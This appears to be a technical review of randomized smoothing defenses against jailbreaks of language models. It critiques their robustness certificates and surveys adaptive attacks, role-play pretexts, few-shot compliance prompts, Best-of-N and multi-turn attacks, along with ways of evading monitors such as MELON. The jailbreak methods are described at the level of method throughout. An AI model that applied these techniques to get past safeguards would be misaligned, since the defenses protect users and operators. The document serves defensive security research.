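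ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

An attack can therefore take at most 1 − ρ of the vote from the winning label. This bound guarantees that the label keeps its majority only when p_A − (1 − ρ) > ½. The paper's proof reaches the same condition, written as a lead over the other label of more than 2 − 2ρ. But the theorem requires a lead of only more than 1 − 2ρ, and the algorithm uses that weaker condition. With two labels, the weaker condition is equivalent to p_A − (1 − ρ) > 0, which guarantees only that the label keeps some votes.

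This error removes the certificate at the recommended setting. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token will appear in 70% of the copies on average. The attacker can then affect 70% of the vote with one change, so even a unanimous vote on the original prompt can't be certified. The table compares the paper's median radii with the largest radii that the condition in its proof would allow. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores 25% on average.

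| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

The paper also calls its certificate deterministic, but it estimates p_A from 100,000 random copies at 99.9% confidence, so the guarantee is statistical. For any given prompt, there is up to a 0.1% chance that the certified radius is too large. For short messages, a defender could run every possible copy instead of sampling. A 16-token message has only 4,368 possible copies that keep 11 tokens, so this would give p_A exactly, but even the exact value wouldn't certify any changes at that setting.

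Even under the mistaken condition, 100,000 samples are also too few to certify the reported average of 14.6 changes. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.99993, which would allow at most seven changes with 70% of the tokens kept.

The paper's stated threat model includes insertions and deletions, but its proof compares the two prompts position by position, so it covers only replacements. A GCG suffix is an insertion, so the guarantee would not cover it even if the radius were correct.

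The 94.1% figure for harmless tasks is also unclear. The paper says this is accuracy on MMLU, but it reports an MMLU score of 67.9% at the same setting, so the two figures can't describe the same test. The loss may well be small, since 67.9% is close to the 68.3% reported with 90% of the tokens kept.

The drop in GCG's success rate is an experimental result and doesn't depend on the proof. But the fine-tuning used 80% of AdvBench's harmful requests, and the paper doesn't report how the fine-tuned model performs without smoothing, so some or most of the improvement could come from the extra safety training.

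## Can smoothing stop jailbreaks written in ordinary language?

Smoothing blocks some ordinary-language jailbreaks on older models, but it works much better against GCG. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's attack success rate on Vicuna from 82% to 47%, whereas it cut GCG's to 1%. Newer defenses replace SmoothLLM's typos with paraphrases, summaries or noise inside the model. Their designers report PAIR success rates mostly between 10% and 30% on models from 2023 and 2024. None of these defenses has a certificate that covers ordinary-language jailbreaks. An independent test on newer models found no consistent benefit from SmoothLLM or from paraphrasing.

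### A pretext survives typos

PAIR uses one language model to rewrite a harmful request, shows it the target model's answer, and has it try again until the target complies. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou et al., 2024) gives an example in which the prompt casts the model as a character in a story, set in a world where crime is legal, who has to commit mail fraud for the plot to advance. The prompt then asks for the steps and dictates the opening words of the answer.

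With q = 5%, swaps put a typo in about 23% of five-letter words. A language model can still read the prompt, including the story, the legal fiction and the request. Unlike a GCG suffix, the pretext is also redundant. Several sentences establish that the scene is fictional, so losing a word from one of them changes little.

Robey and colleagues tested PAIR in the same JailbreakBench comparison as GCG, with ten copies and q = 5%. The table gives PAIR's success rate in percent.

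| Model | No defense | Dictionary words only | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82 | 82 | 81 | 47 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 | 76 | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 50 | 43 | 25 |
| Average | 53 | 53 | 35.75 | 21.25 |

Deleting words that aren't in a dictionary has no effect on PAIR, because its prompts are made of real words. The perplexity filter does almost as well as SmoothLLM on GPT-3.5 but barely helps on Vicuna. PAIR generates new prompts for each target, so the ones for GPT-3.5 may have been worded more strangely, but Robey and colleagues don't explain the difference. In their main text, they also report that SmoothLLM achieves a 29-fold reduction on GPT-3.5, but that figure comes from the best of many settings, and the table shows a sixfold reduction.

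Later tests were less favorable to SmoothLLM. Three teams used it as a baseline for their own defenses: Ji and colleagues, whose team included Robey; Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*; and Lin and colleagues. The table shows PAIR's success rate in percent, without and with SmoothLLM. The ranges cover swaps, insertions and patches.

| Test | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 |
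|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | 82 → 47 | 76 → 12 |
| Ji and colleagues | 100 → 46–56 | 92 → 60–62 |
| Hase and colleagues | 84 → 66 | Not tested |
| Lin and colleagues | 98 → 52 | 56 → 34 |

SmoothLLM at best halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna, and neither later test on GPT-3.5 showed a reduction close to sixfold. Success rates without a defense also vary widely between papers. For Llama 2, the rate is 4% in Robey and colleagues' test, 12% in Lin and colleagues', and 86% in Ji and colleagues', so only comparisons within one test are informative.

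SmoothLLM probably stops some PAIR prompts because they barely work to begin with. PAIR stops once a prompt succeeds, and a prompt that succeeded by luck may fail after any small change. The prompts that get past SmoothLLM seem to withstand such changes. Under Robey and colleagues' tilted vote, PAIR still succeeded 43% of the time on Vicuna. It seems likely that this rule lets a single refusal among ten copies stop an attack. If so, most of the prompts that beat the ordinary vote must have worked in all ten copies, and running more copies would do little against them.

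### Rewriting the prompt instead of scrambling it

Ji and colleagues' defense, SemanticSmooth, uses a language model to rewrite each copy of the prompt while keeping its meaning. There are seven kinds of rewrite: correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. SemanticSmooth otherwise works like SmoothLLM.

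The best rewrite depends on the prompt. A spelling correction destroys much of a GCG suffix but leaves a PAIR prompt intact. A summary may drop PAIR's pretext, but it may also drop details that a harmless user needs. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to read each prompt and assign a probability to each of the seven rewrites. They rewarded it when the model refused a jailbreak and when it answered a harmless prompt correctly:

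maximize E[−JUDGE(LLM(T(x′)))] + E[CORRECT(LLM(T(x)))].

Here x′ is a jailbreak, x is a harmless prompt, and T is a rewrite sampled using the network's probabilities. JUDGE is 1 if the model answers and −1 if it refuses, and CORRECT is 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. The training set had only 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 harmless instructions. The network learned to summarize or reformat attacks and to make light edits to harmless prompts.

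The table shows results on Vicuna for 50 harmful requests. The AutoDAN attack refines handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. The last two columns show performance on harmless prompts, measured by how often the model meets the requirements in an instruction and how often GPT-4 prefers its answers to those of an older model.

| Defense | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Requirements met | Answers preferred |
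|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM (swaps) | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Paraphrases only | 40% | 52% | 40.7% | 76.0% |
| Summaries only | 28% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Random choice of rewrite | 44% | 44% | 30.7% | 68.2% |
| Learned choice of rewrite | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 84.4% |
| Erase-and-check | 10% | 2% | 22.9% | 62.8% |

With the learned choice, PAIR's success rate also fell from 86% to 24% on Llama 2 and from 92% to 28% on GPT-3.5, and AutoDAN's fell to zero on both. But Llama 2 met only 31.1% of the requirements in harmless instructions, compared with 44.7% without a defense.

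Most of the protection comes from summarizing. On Vicuna, the learned choice stopped only four more of the 50 PAIR attacks than summaries alone, and ten successes in 50 attempts are consistent with a true rate from 11% to 33%. The stronger argument for the learned choice is that it damages harmless prompts much less. Training the network on PAIR prompts may have inflated its PAIR results, but it also did well against AutoDAN, which it never trained on.

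Erase-and-check had the lowest attack success rates in this table, but it scored poorly on harmless prompts, which Ji and colleagues attribute to frequent false alarms.

In December 2025, Ji, Hou and colleagues published a conference version that adds handwritten jailbreaks and a random-search attack. In its abstract, they claim "strong robustness" rather than the state-of-the-art robustness claimed in the 2024 abstract.

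### A rewrite can carry the attack with it

Summarizing a PAIR prompt may not remove its fictional context, although Ji and colleagues expected that it could. In their own example, the summary of a mail-fraud prompt still describes a character in a fictional story who needs to commit mail fraud, and it still includes the instruction to begin with "Sure, here is an explanation".

Rewriting can even turn gibberish into a readable jailbreak. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts and sorted the results by hand. Vicuna dropped the suffix in 17 cases and turned it into an ordinary instruction in the other 83. Of these instructions, 25 were for an unusual output format, such as a poem, 23 for computer code, 17 for a change of tone, 10 for a role-play and 8 for another language. In a request about identity theft, for example, the suffix became an instruction to use mathematical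 concepts humorously.

These paraphrases seem to reflect how Vicuna had read the suffixes. Ji and colleagues showed people an answer to one GCG prompt, along with paraphrases of two GCG prompts for the same request, and asked which prompt had produced the answer. People chose correctly 74% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Ji and colleagues present this as a way to interpret GCG, but it also shows that the rewriting model can pass the attack on in cleaner prose. Because that model reads the attacker's text, an attacker might also give it instructions directly, such as to preserve a certain paragraph word for word. Hase and colleagues warn that a defense with a second language model has to protect that model too. SemanticSmooth can use the target model for the rewriting, which avoids a second model but relies on the one the attacker is already trying to manipulate.

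Rewriting also rules out certificates that count edits, because a single added word could change every paraphrased copy and a whole added paragraph might change none. The defender can calculate how likely a model is to write a particular paraphrase of a particular prompt, but can't do this for every prompt the attacker might send. Ji and colleagues don't claim a certificate.

### Adding noise inside the model

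RESTA, a defense by Hase and colleagues, adds random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model. It doesn't change the text, and it needs neither a rewriting model nor a judge.

1. Make ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and add independent noise to each copy.
2. Run the model on every copy. Each run proposes a next token for the answer.
3. Add the most frequently proposed token to the answer and to all ten copies.
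4. Repeat until the answer has 20 tokens. The model then finishes the answer alone, from the clean prompt and those 20 tokens.

RESTA votes only on the opening because models usually continue as they begin, a tendency that GCG also exploits. Stopping the vote after 20 tokens takes less computation than generating ten full answers. But the vote could fail to stop an answer that opens with a warning and then complies. RESTA picks the most frequent token even if it lacks a majority. If four copies produce "Sure", three produce "I" and three produce "Sorry", the answer begins with "Sure", even though the other six copies might have led to refusals.

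Hase and colleagues tried several kinds of noise. Against PAIR, the best kind changed only the length of each embedding e:

e → e + z · e/‖e‖,

where z is a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They chose this form in case the direction of an embedding carries most of its meaning. The table shows their results for PAIR on Vicuna. They used a newer version of the preference test, so that column isn't comparable with Ji and colleagues' results.

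| Defense | PAIR success | Requirements met | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 47.0% | 61.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 65.8% | 24.0% | 27.8% |
| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 60.5% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 30.4% | 27.5% | 50.3% |

Light noise barely harms ordinary use but lets half of the attacks through, and noise heavy enough to stop more of them makes the model much worse at following instructions. Hase and colleagues also tested a version of RESTA that kept the vote on opening tokens but used typos instead of embedding noise. PAIR succeeded against it 63.4% of the time, about as often as against SmoothLLM, so most of RESTA's advantage comes from the embedding noise.

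A real defender couldn't make some of the choices in these tests. Hase and colleagues report results with different kinds and amounts of noise for different attacks, but a deployed system would need one setting for all of them. RESTA also requires access to the model's embeddings, so customers who use a model only through an online service can't add it themselves.

RESTA uses Gaussian noise, but the certified guarantee that Gaussian smoothing gives image classifiers doesn't apply to it. Noise that only stretches or shrinks an embedding can't make two tokens look alike if their embeddings point in different directions.

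### Scrambling, then repairing

Lin and colleagues' DR-Smoothing, released in May 2026, combines the two approaches. It randomly changes characters, or inserts, replaces or deletes words, in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites before the model answers. Lin and colleagues argue that the two steps don't cancel each other out, because the random changes affect only a few words while the rewriting uses the meaning of the whole prompt.

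The table compares attack success rates in percent. For both SemanticSmooth and DR-Smoothing, the choice of rewrite is learned. AutoDAN-Turbo is a newer attack that discovers and combines jailbreak strategies.

| Attack and model | No defense | SmoothLLM | SemanticSmooth | DR-Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna | 98 | 52 | 22 | 20 |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5 | 32 | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 56 | 34 | 24 | 12 |
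| AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna | 80 | 52 | 44 | 38 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Qwen2.5 | 60 | 53 | 46 | 38 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, GPT-3.5 | 64 | 56 | 38 | 31 |

These results support Ji and colleagues' finding that rewriting a prompt works better than adding typos to it. Scrambling the prompt first helps only a little more, except on GPT-3.5, and AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeds about a third of the time. Both rewriting defenses preserve ordinary performance much better than SmoothLLM does. Vicuna correctly followed 38.1% of harmless instructions without a defense, 36.7% with DR-Smoothing and 19.8% with SmoothLLM.

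A separate experiment compared character changes with word changes, using ten copies and q = 10%. Character changes left PAIR with a success rate of 72% to 78%, while word changes reduced it to between 50% and 60%. Character changes worked better against GCG, leaving a success rate of 3% to 10%, compared with 17% to 26% for word changes. This fits the idea that PAIR depends on what the words mean, while GCG depends on their exact spelling. Lin and colleagues report that SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate from the same undefended 98% to 52%, which is hard to reconcile with the character results here, although the settings may have differed.

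The paper's title calls DR-Smoothing a guaranteed defense. The guarantee concerns α, the probability that the model refuses a single altered copy. If

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)),

the vote produces a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε. With ten copies and ε = 0.05, α has to be at least 0.89. The theorem therefore assumes that the model already refuses nearly nine out of ten altered copies, and proves that the majority will then usually be a refusal. It gives no reason to expect such a high α for a persuasive prompt.

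The bound that Lin and colleagues call tight requires a higher α than necessary. An exact binomial calculation puts the chance of refusal at 95% when α is about 0.70 and above 99.9% when α is 0.89.

To connect α to the amount of scrambling, they assume that α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq, so refusals rise at a rate of at least L as q increases. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, so it would make α(0) + Lq an upper bound on α(q), not a lower one. The inequality is a new assumption that scrambling breaks the attack. Like k-instability in SmoothLLM's certificate, it's plausible for a GCG suffix but doubtful for a role-play.

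### Newer models and longer conversations

The evidence for RESTA and DR-Smoothing comes only from their designers' tests. Hase and colleagues used Vicuna and Llama 2, both from 2023. Lin and colleagues added GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5, a small open model from 2024. All of these models are obsolete, and newer ones may respond differently to the pretexts and the noise.

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth on the same six newer open models used to test erase-and-check. The models have 14 to 35 billion parameters. The 100 semantic jailbreaks came from more than 40 public sources. On average, 15.17% succeeded with SmoothLLM, compared with 13.33% without a defense. If each model received each prompt once, the difference is 11 successes in 600 attempts, which could easily be chance. But there was no sign that SmoothLLM halved the success rate, as it had for PAIR on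 Vicuna in earlier tests. SmoothLLM raised the success rate on two of the six models, by up to 14 percentage points, and SemanticSmooth raised it on three, by up to 8.

The models themselves refused most of these prompts, so the defenses had less room to help than on Vicuna. Pratap and colleagues conclude that, for attacks of the same type, the choice of model matters more than the choice of defense. Some of their erase-and-check results are inconsistent, so their figures for individual models deserve some caution. The researchers didn't tune the prompts to any defense, which should have made the attacks easier to defend against.

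Two papers that introduce new attacks report similar weaknesses. *CCJA* (2025) finds that SmoothLLM defends well against GCG but struggles with coherent text, including prompts from AutoDAN and from CCJA itself. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its attack succeeded 92% of the time without a defense and 96% to 100% of the time against SmoothLLM. The paper suggests that altered prompts may fall outside the text that safety training covers. Voting alone could also explain the increase, because an attack that works on 92% of altered copies would win a majority vote over ten copies more than 99.9% of the time. The paper's SmoothLLM results for PAIR and AutoDAN match Ji and colleagues' published figures exactly, so they don't count as new evidence.

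Attacks spread over several messages are probably even harder for smoothing to stop. An attacker might start by asking what a common chemical is used for, then work toward the harmful request through a series of innocent-looking questions. Each message can be harmless by itself, with no pretext for typos or paraphrases to disrupt. If the defense alters only the latest message, it also leaves the context from earlier messages intact.

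Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured one such attack, ActorBreaker, on ten models released up to 2025. It succeeded 61% of the time on average, compared with 50% for PAIR. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ActorBreaker succeeded 35.5% of the time and PAIR 14%. Defenses that worked well against PAIR were less effective against ActorBreaker. On two small open models, a detector that reads the model's internal activations prevented 96% to 97% of PAIR's successes, but only 32% and 46% of ActorBreaker's.

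Xu and colleagues list SmoothLLM in their survey but didn't include it in these tests. Pratap and colleagues' multi-turn experiment covered only monitoring of whole conversations, which missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks. SmoothLLM, SemanticSmooth, RESTA and DR-Smoothing were all evaluated on single prompts, so smoothing's effectiveness against multi-turn attacks remains unmeasured.

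## What happens when the attacker knows the defense?

SmoothLLM does much worse against attacks designed to beat it than against ordinary GCG. An attack built from examples of compliance and adapted to SmoothLLM in 2024 succeeded at least 80% of the time on Llama 2, compared with less than 1% for ordinary GCG. A stronger version of GCG succeeded in 32% to 38% of attempts on three models. It succeeded less often against defenses that alter whole tokens, but those results may be misleading, because random noise can make an attacker's search fail without removing the weakness.

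### Testing against an informed attacker

Many published results for smoothing come from attacks tuned on an undefended model and then replayed against the defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and designs prompts to beat it. Computer security researchers normally assume that attackers know how a system works, so that its safety doesn't depend on keeping the design secret.

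Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers should test language model defenses against attackers with large amounts of computing power. They point out that variants of simple, known attacks often broke image defenses. They consider the testing of language model defenses today even worse than the testing of image defenses a decade ago, because many teams reuse fixed lists of old jailbreaks or run the GCG attack unchanged.

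"The Attacker Moves Second" reports attacks on 12 defenses that succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most. The defenses were safety prompts, models trained on known attacks, filters, and defenses that rely on information hidden from the attacker. None was a smoothing defense or erase-and-check, so the 90% figure can't be applied to SmoothLLM.

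One of their results shows how much knowing a defense can help an attacker. MELON protects AI agents from instructions planted in the documents they read. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. An automated search designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When given full details of the method, the search succeeded 95% of the time by finding planted text that told the agent to behave differently in the second run.

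### How noise can hide a weakness

At each step, GCG keeps the candidate suffix with the lowest loss. Against a randomized defense, the loss also depends on which characters the defense alters, so a better suffix can score worse by chance.

Suppose a new token in the suffix would lower the average loss by 0.01, but the loss varies between altered copies with a standard deviation of 0.5. The attacker would learn almost nothing from comparing the old and new suffixes on one copy each, and would need about 20,000 copies of each for the difference to reach two standard errors. An attack that averages over too few copies will probably miss the better suffix.

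A defense can make gradients useless for finding an attack, through randomness or a step that has no gradient, while leaving the model just as vulnerable. Researchers call this problem obfuscated gradients. Several of the image defenses that attackers broke in 2018 failed this way. The certificate for image smoothing rules out this risk within its radius, but SmoothLLM's certificate doesn't, because it assumes that the adversarial suffix is fragile.

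A defense that forces the attacker to use more computation is still useful, but Nasr and colleagues would not consider it secure if ordinary hardware can supply that computation. Their example is a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours.

### SmoothLLM's test on a substitute

Robey and colleagues call adaptive attacks the gold standard for testing and devote an appendix to attacking their own defense, SmoothLLM. They first argue that GCG can't attack it adaptively, because GCG needs gradients and SmoothLLM has none. SmoothLLM takes a majority vote and picks an answer at random, and neither step has a gradient.

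This argument is flawed. A judge's verdict on an ordinary chat model's answer isn't differentiable either, so the same argument would make an undefended model immune to GCG. GCG gets around this by optimizing a substitute, the probability that the answer begins with a compliant phrase, as Robey and colleagues explain in the same appendix. An attacker can also search without gradients.

They then looked for a differentiable substitute for SmoothLLM. The obvious choice was the average loss over many altered copies, but typos change how a text splits into tokens. The copies ended up with different numbers of tokens, so their gradients couldn't be combined. Robey and colleagues therefore altered whole tokens, which keeps every copy the same length, and had GCG minimize

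(1/N) · Σⱼ L(request + Zⱼ),

where Z₁ to Z_N are copies of the suffix with q% of their tokens changed at random, and L is GCG's usual loss. They tried the resulting suffixes on the real SmoothLLM with ten copies and a simple majority vote. The suffixes did no better than ones tuned on an undefended model, and the 2024 version of the paper describes SmoothLLM as resistant to adaptive GCG attacks.

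These suffixes would have proved SmoothLLM vulnerable if they had worked, but their failure shows only that this substitute didn't produce suffixes that transfer. The substitute differs from SmoothLLM in ways that could explain the failure. It leaves the request intact, whereas SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt. Its noise is also milder for the same q. In a suffix of 20 tokens and 96 characters, changing 10% of the tokens affects two tokens, while changing 10% of the characters affects about eight tokens and can shift the boundaries between them. An attacker targeting SmoothLLM would need suffixes that survive this heavier damage.

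The published chart gives success rates only against SmoothLLM itself, so it doesn't show whether GCG also failed against the substitute. If it did, that would suggest that robust suffixes are hard to find. If GCG beat the substitute with suffixes that then failed against SmoothLLM, that would suggest that the substitute was a poor approximation of the real defense.

### A stronger version of GCG

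Chen and colleagues built an attack called I²-GCG for white-box tests, in which the attacker can see everything about the model and its defense. It tunes the suffix on the complete defended system and makes sure the suffix splits into the same tokens during the search and the final test. It uses no gradients and starts each search from the suffix it found for the previous request.

They measured how much these choices matter by attacking Llama 3 behind a perplexity filter, using 50 AdvBench requests and running each version three times.

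| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full attack, up to 500 steps | 99.3% |
| Full attack, 100 steps | 88.0% |
| 100 steps, with gradients | 42.7% |
| 100 steps, same starting suffix for every request | 36.0% |
| 100 steps, tokens not matched | 9.3% |
| 100 steps, tuned on the model without the filter | 8.0% |

A researcher who ran only the last version would have concluded that the filter stops 92% of attacks. The 100-step attack that gets past the filter takes about 11 minutes per request. The attack also worked better without gradients, which further weakens the argument that SmoothLLM's lack of gradients makes it safe from adaptive attacks.

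Chen and colleagues then tested several defenses on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using 20-token suffixes. The table shows the share of attacks that ended in a refusal, as a range over the three models. The attacker tuned the suffix on the undefended model in the middle column and on the defended model in the last column.

| Defense | Attacker ignores the defense | Attacker targets the defense |
|---|---|---|
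| Perplexity filter | 70–100% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals added to the prompt | 94–100% | 0% |
| Safety reminder added to the prompt | 86–100% | 0% |
| Safety prompt tuned against attacks | 86–100% | 0–2% |
| Random token replacement | 92–100% | 82–86% |
| Random token masking | 86–100% | 80–88% |
| SmoothLLM | Not reported | 62–68% |

The first four defenses, which are deterministic and so treat the same prompt the same way every time, lost nearly all of their protection. The randomized defenses lost much less. The two token-level defenses altered 25% of the tokens and had a second model repair the text. Chen and colleagues describe them as answering a single altered copy, without taking a vote.

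The SmoothLLM results correspond to attack success rates of 32% to 38%. In Robey and colleagues' best settings, ordinary GCG succeeded less than 1% of the time. The settings and models differ somewhat, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the earlier adaptive test missed a weakness.

### Why the remaining robustness may not be real

Chen and colleagues call the figures for randomized defenses loose upper bounds on robustness. They think true robustness is much lower, for two reasons. First, randomness obstructs the search for attacks. Second, a 20-token suffix can turn a harmful request into a safe one, for example by asking for a refusal, so robustness to suffixes of this length should be low.

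The second reason is weaker than the first. A suffix that asks for a refusal could get a prompt past a safety filter, but it wouldn't get a harmful answer from the chat model, and this experiment measured the chat model's answers. The example shows that a filter's label can change, but not that a successful jailbreak exists for the 62% to 88% of attempts that failed.

The judge could also make the defenses look weaker than they are. It only checks for refusal phrases, like the one in the original SmoothLLM tests, so it can count confused replies as jailbreaks. The sample is small too. SmoothLLM's 62% on Vicuna is 31 refusals out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 74%.

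Chen and colleagues' certificates don't show how often SmoothLLM can fail against a 20-token suffix on a chat model, because they apply to safety filters and, at their default setting, cover far fewer than 20 tokens. The experiment shows that SmoothLLM can fail about a third of the time in this case, according to this judge, but nothing rules out a much higher rate.

Tests of the faster versions of erase-and-check have a similar limitation. Kumar and colleagues tuned their suffixes to fool the safety filter without accounting for the erasing, so the high detection rates for RandEC and GreedyEC could fall against an attacker who targets the whole procedure. The full version doesn't need to be tested against the attacks its theorem covers.

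### Attacking with examples of compliance

A suffix tuned token by token may be the wrong choice against a defense that damages individual tokens. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead used few-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented examples of a model complying with other harmful requests so that the target continues the pattern. They generated the examples with a model that had weaker safety training.

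Plain examples failed against well-defended models, so Zheng and colleagues made two changes. They inserted the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, which made the model more likely to continue with an answer. They also searched randomly through combinations of examples, keeping a change if it made the model more likely to begin with a compliant reply. The search requires access to the model's output probabilities but not its gradients.

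The adapted attack on SmoothLLM searched for combinations of examples that still worked after random alterations. With eight examples per prompt, it succeeded at least 80% of the time against insertions, swaps and patches, in tests on Llama 2 with 50 AdvBench requests and q from 5% to 20%. Success fell as q rose, especially with fewer examples. With no added defense, the eight-example attack succeeded 96% of the time according to a trained classifier and 100% according to keyword matching. A perplexity filter didn't lower either figure.

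The attack probably survives typos because its effect is spread over several long examples. A few damaged words leave the pattern clear, as they do in a role-play, and SmoothLLM's certificate gives no useful guarantee for such a prompt.

These results come from one small model released in 2023, and they don't separate the benefit of adapting the search from the benefit of using examples. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that examples alone can be a problem. They ran an earlier few-shot attack that used five examples and did not adapt to the defense. Vicuna refused 66% of these prompts when undefended, 30% with random masking, and 16% with random token replacement. On Llama 3, refusals fell from 86% to 69% and 73%, respectively. Some of the apparent jailbreaks may be confused replies, but the results raise the possibility that altering a prompt can make a model less likely to refuse it.

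### Best-of-N: random alterations as an attack

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) turned this effect into an attack. The attack makes random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambling letters within words, changing capitalization and replacing characters. These changes resemble SmoothLLM's. The attacker submits altered versions until the model gives a harmful answer or the attacker reaches a limit on attempts. The attack needs no gradients, output probabilities or knowledge of the model.

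Best-of-N Jailbreaking tested 159 harmful requests from HarmBench on models that were current in 2024. With up to 10,000 altered versions of each request, the attack succeeded on 89% of the requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking Claude once, with no alterations, worked 0.6% of the time, and 100 altered versions were enough for 41% of the requests.

Part of this success comes from randomness in the model's answers, since even an unaltered request may eventually get a harmful reply. Hughes and colleagues measured this by sending the same unaltered request 500 times. With 500 altered versions, the success rate was 3.5 to 22 times as high, depending on the model. They found no link between particular alterations and particular requests, and concluded that the attack works by adding variety to the input.

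Success rises steadily with the number of tries, n. Hughes and colleagues fit it with the power law

−log(ASR) = a · n^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model. Using results from the first 1,000 tries, the formula predicted text success rates at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law and argues that b changes as the number of tries grows. In Biroli's model, requests differ in difficulty in such a way that the failure rate eventually falls faster than any fixed power law predicts. This would make persistent attackers more dangerous than the original formula suggests, and Hughes and colleagues did find that their forecasts were too low for the models that proved easiest to break. Biroli's evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly with noise added to embeddings, though the model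 also fit a smaller test with altered characters.

Best-of-N doesn't show that SmoothLLM's vote fails. A Best-of-N attacker needs one harmful answer among thousands, while SmoothLLM returns one only if most of the altered copies of a prompt produce one. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each copy, it will succeed on most of ten copies about twice in ten billion attempts.

The danger comes from altered prompts that work more reliably. When Hughes and colleagues reran their successful text prompts, these worked again 15% to 46% of the time on average, depending on the model. If each of SmoothLLM's copies had a 15% chance of producing a harmful answer, the attack would win a vote of ten copies 0.14% of the time. At 46%, it would win 28% of the time, and an attacker who submitted the prompt ten times would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The typos SmoothLLM adds would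 probably lower these chances, since the prompts were found by luck, but an attacker could also search for more reliable ones.

A defense that answers a single altered copy lacks the protection of a vote across many copies. Each time the attacker resubmits the same request, the defense makes a new random alteration, which gives the model another chance to comply. The Best-of-N attack deliberately creates these chances by altering the request at random and resubmitting it.

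## What do the guarantees leave uncovered?

The certificates for jailbreak defenses cover narrowly defined changes to a single prompt. They don't cover an attacker who rewords the request, spreads it over several messages, or finds a request that the filter misses. Similar guarantees fit better when a third party plants text in a web page or document that the model reads, because that attacker controls only part of the input.

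| Certificate | Property guaranteed | Attacks covered | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | A calculated probability that the judge won't count the returned answer as a jailbreak | One given suffix | The suffix fails exactly when at least k of its characters change |
| SmoothLLM, (k, ε) version | A lower bound on the same probability | One given suffix | After k or more changes, the suffix works with probability at most ε |
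| Erase-and-check | The procedure flags attacked requests at least as often as its filter flags the plain ones | Any suffix of up to d tokens on an unchanged request (or inserted blocks and scattered tokens, with more checks) | None about how the attack works |
| Smoothed filters | The filter's average verdict on altered copies stays above the threshold | Any replacement of a few tokens, often about two | None about how the attack works, but the defender needs many copies to estimate the average |

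### Rewording doesn't fit an edit budget

The guarantees cover prompts within a set number of word edits, but the number of edits doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed. "Write a birthday email" is one word edit away from "Write a phishing email". "Draft a message from a bank that gets customers to reveal their passwords" asks for the same thing as the phishing request, but is 12 edits away from it. A certificate that covered everything within 12 edits of the phishing request would include every possible prompt of up to 12 words, so the filter would have to flag them all. A better filter or more computation can't fix this.

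Image certificates have a similar weakness. Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacker can escape a certificate with a kind of change that it measures badly. A radius of 0.64 allows a change of 163 brightness levels in one pixel value, but less than half a level per value if all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 color photograph change equally. Rotating the picture slightly can also take it outside the radius, though a person would see the same scene.

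Rewording also lets the attacker search for requests that the filter or judge gets wrong, and every certificate in the table inherits those errors.

An attacker can defeat even a perfect filter by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Each question has honest uses, so the filter should let it through. The attacker can also ask the questions in separate conversations, so that no single conversation contains the whole task.

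### Is a certified system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that it may provide more "security theater" than protection. One of their main objections is that an input can receive a certificate even after an attacker has tampered with it. Researchers avoid this problem by certifying test inputs whose correct labels they know, but an operator sees only a new prompt, the label "safe" and a radius. If the filter has mislabeled a jailbreak as safe, a large radius means only that small changes to the prompt won't change that label.

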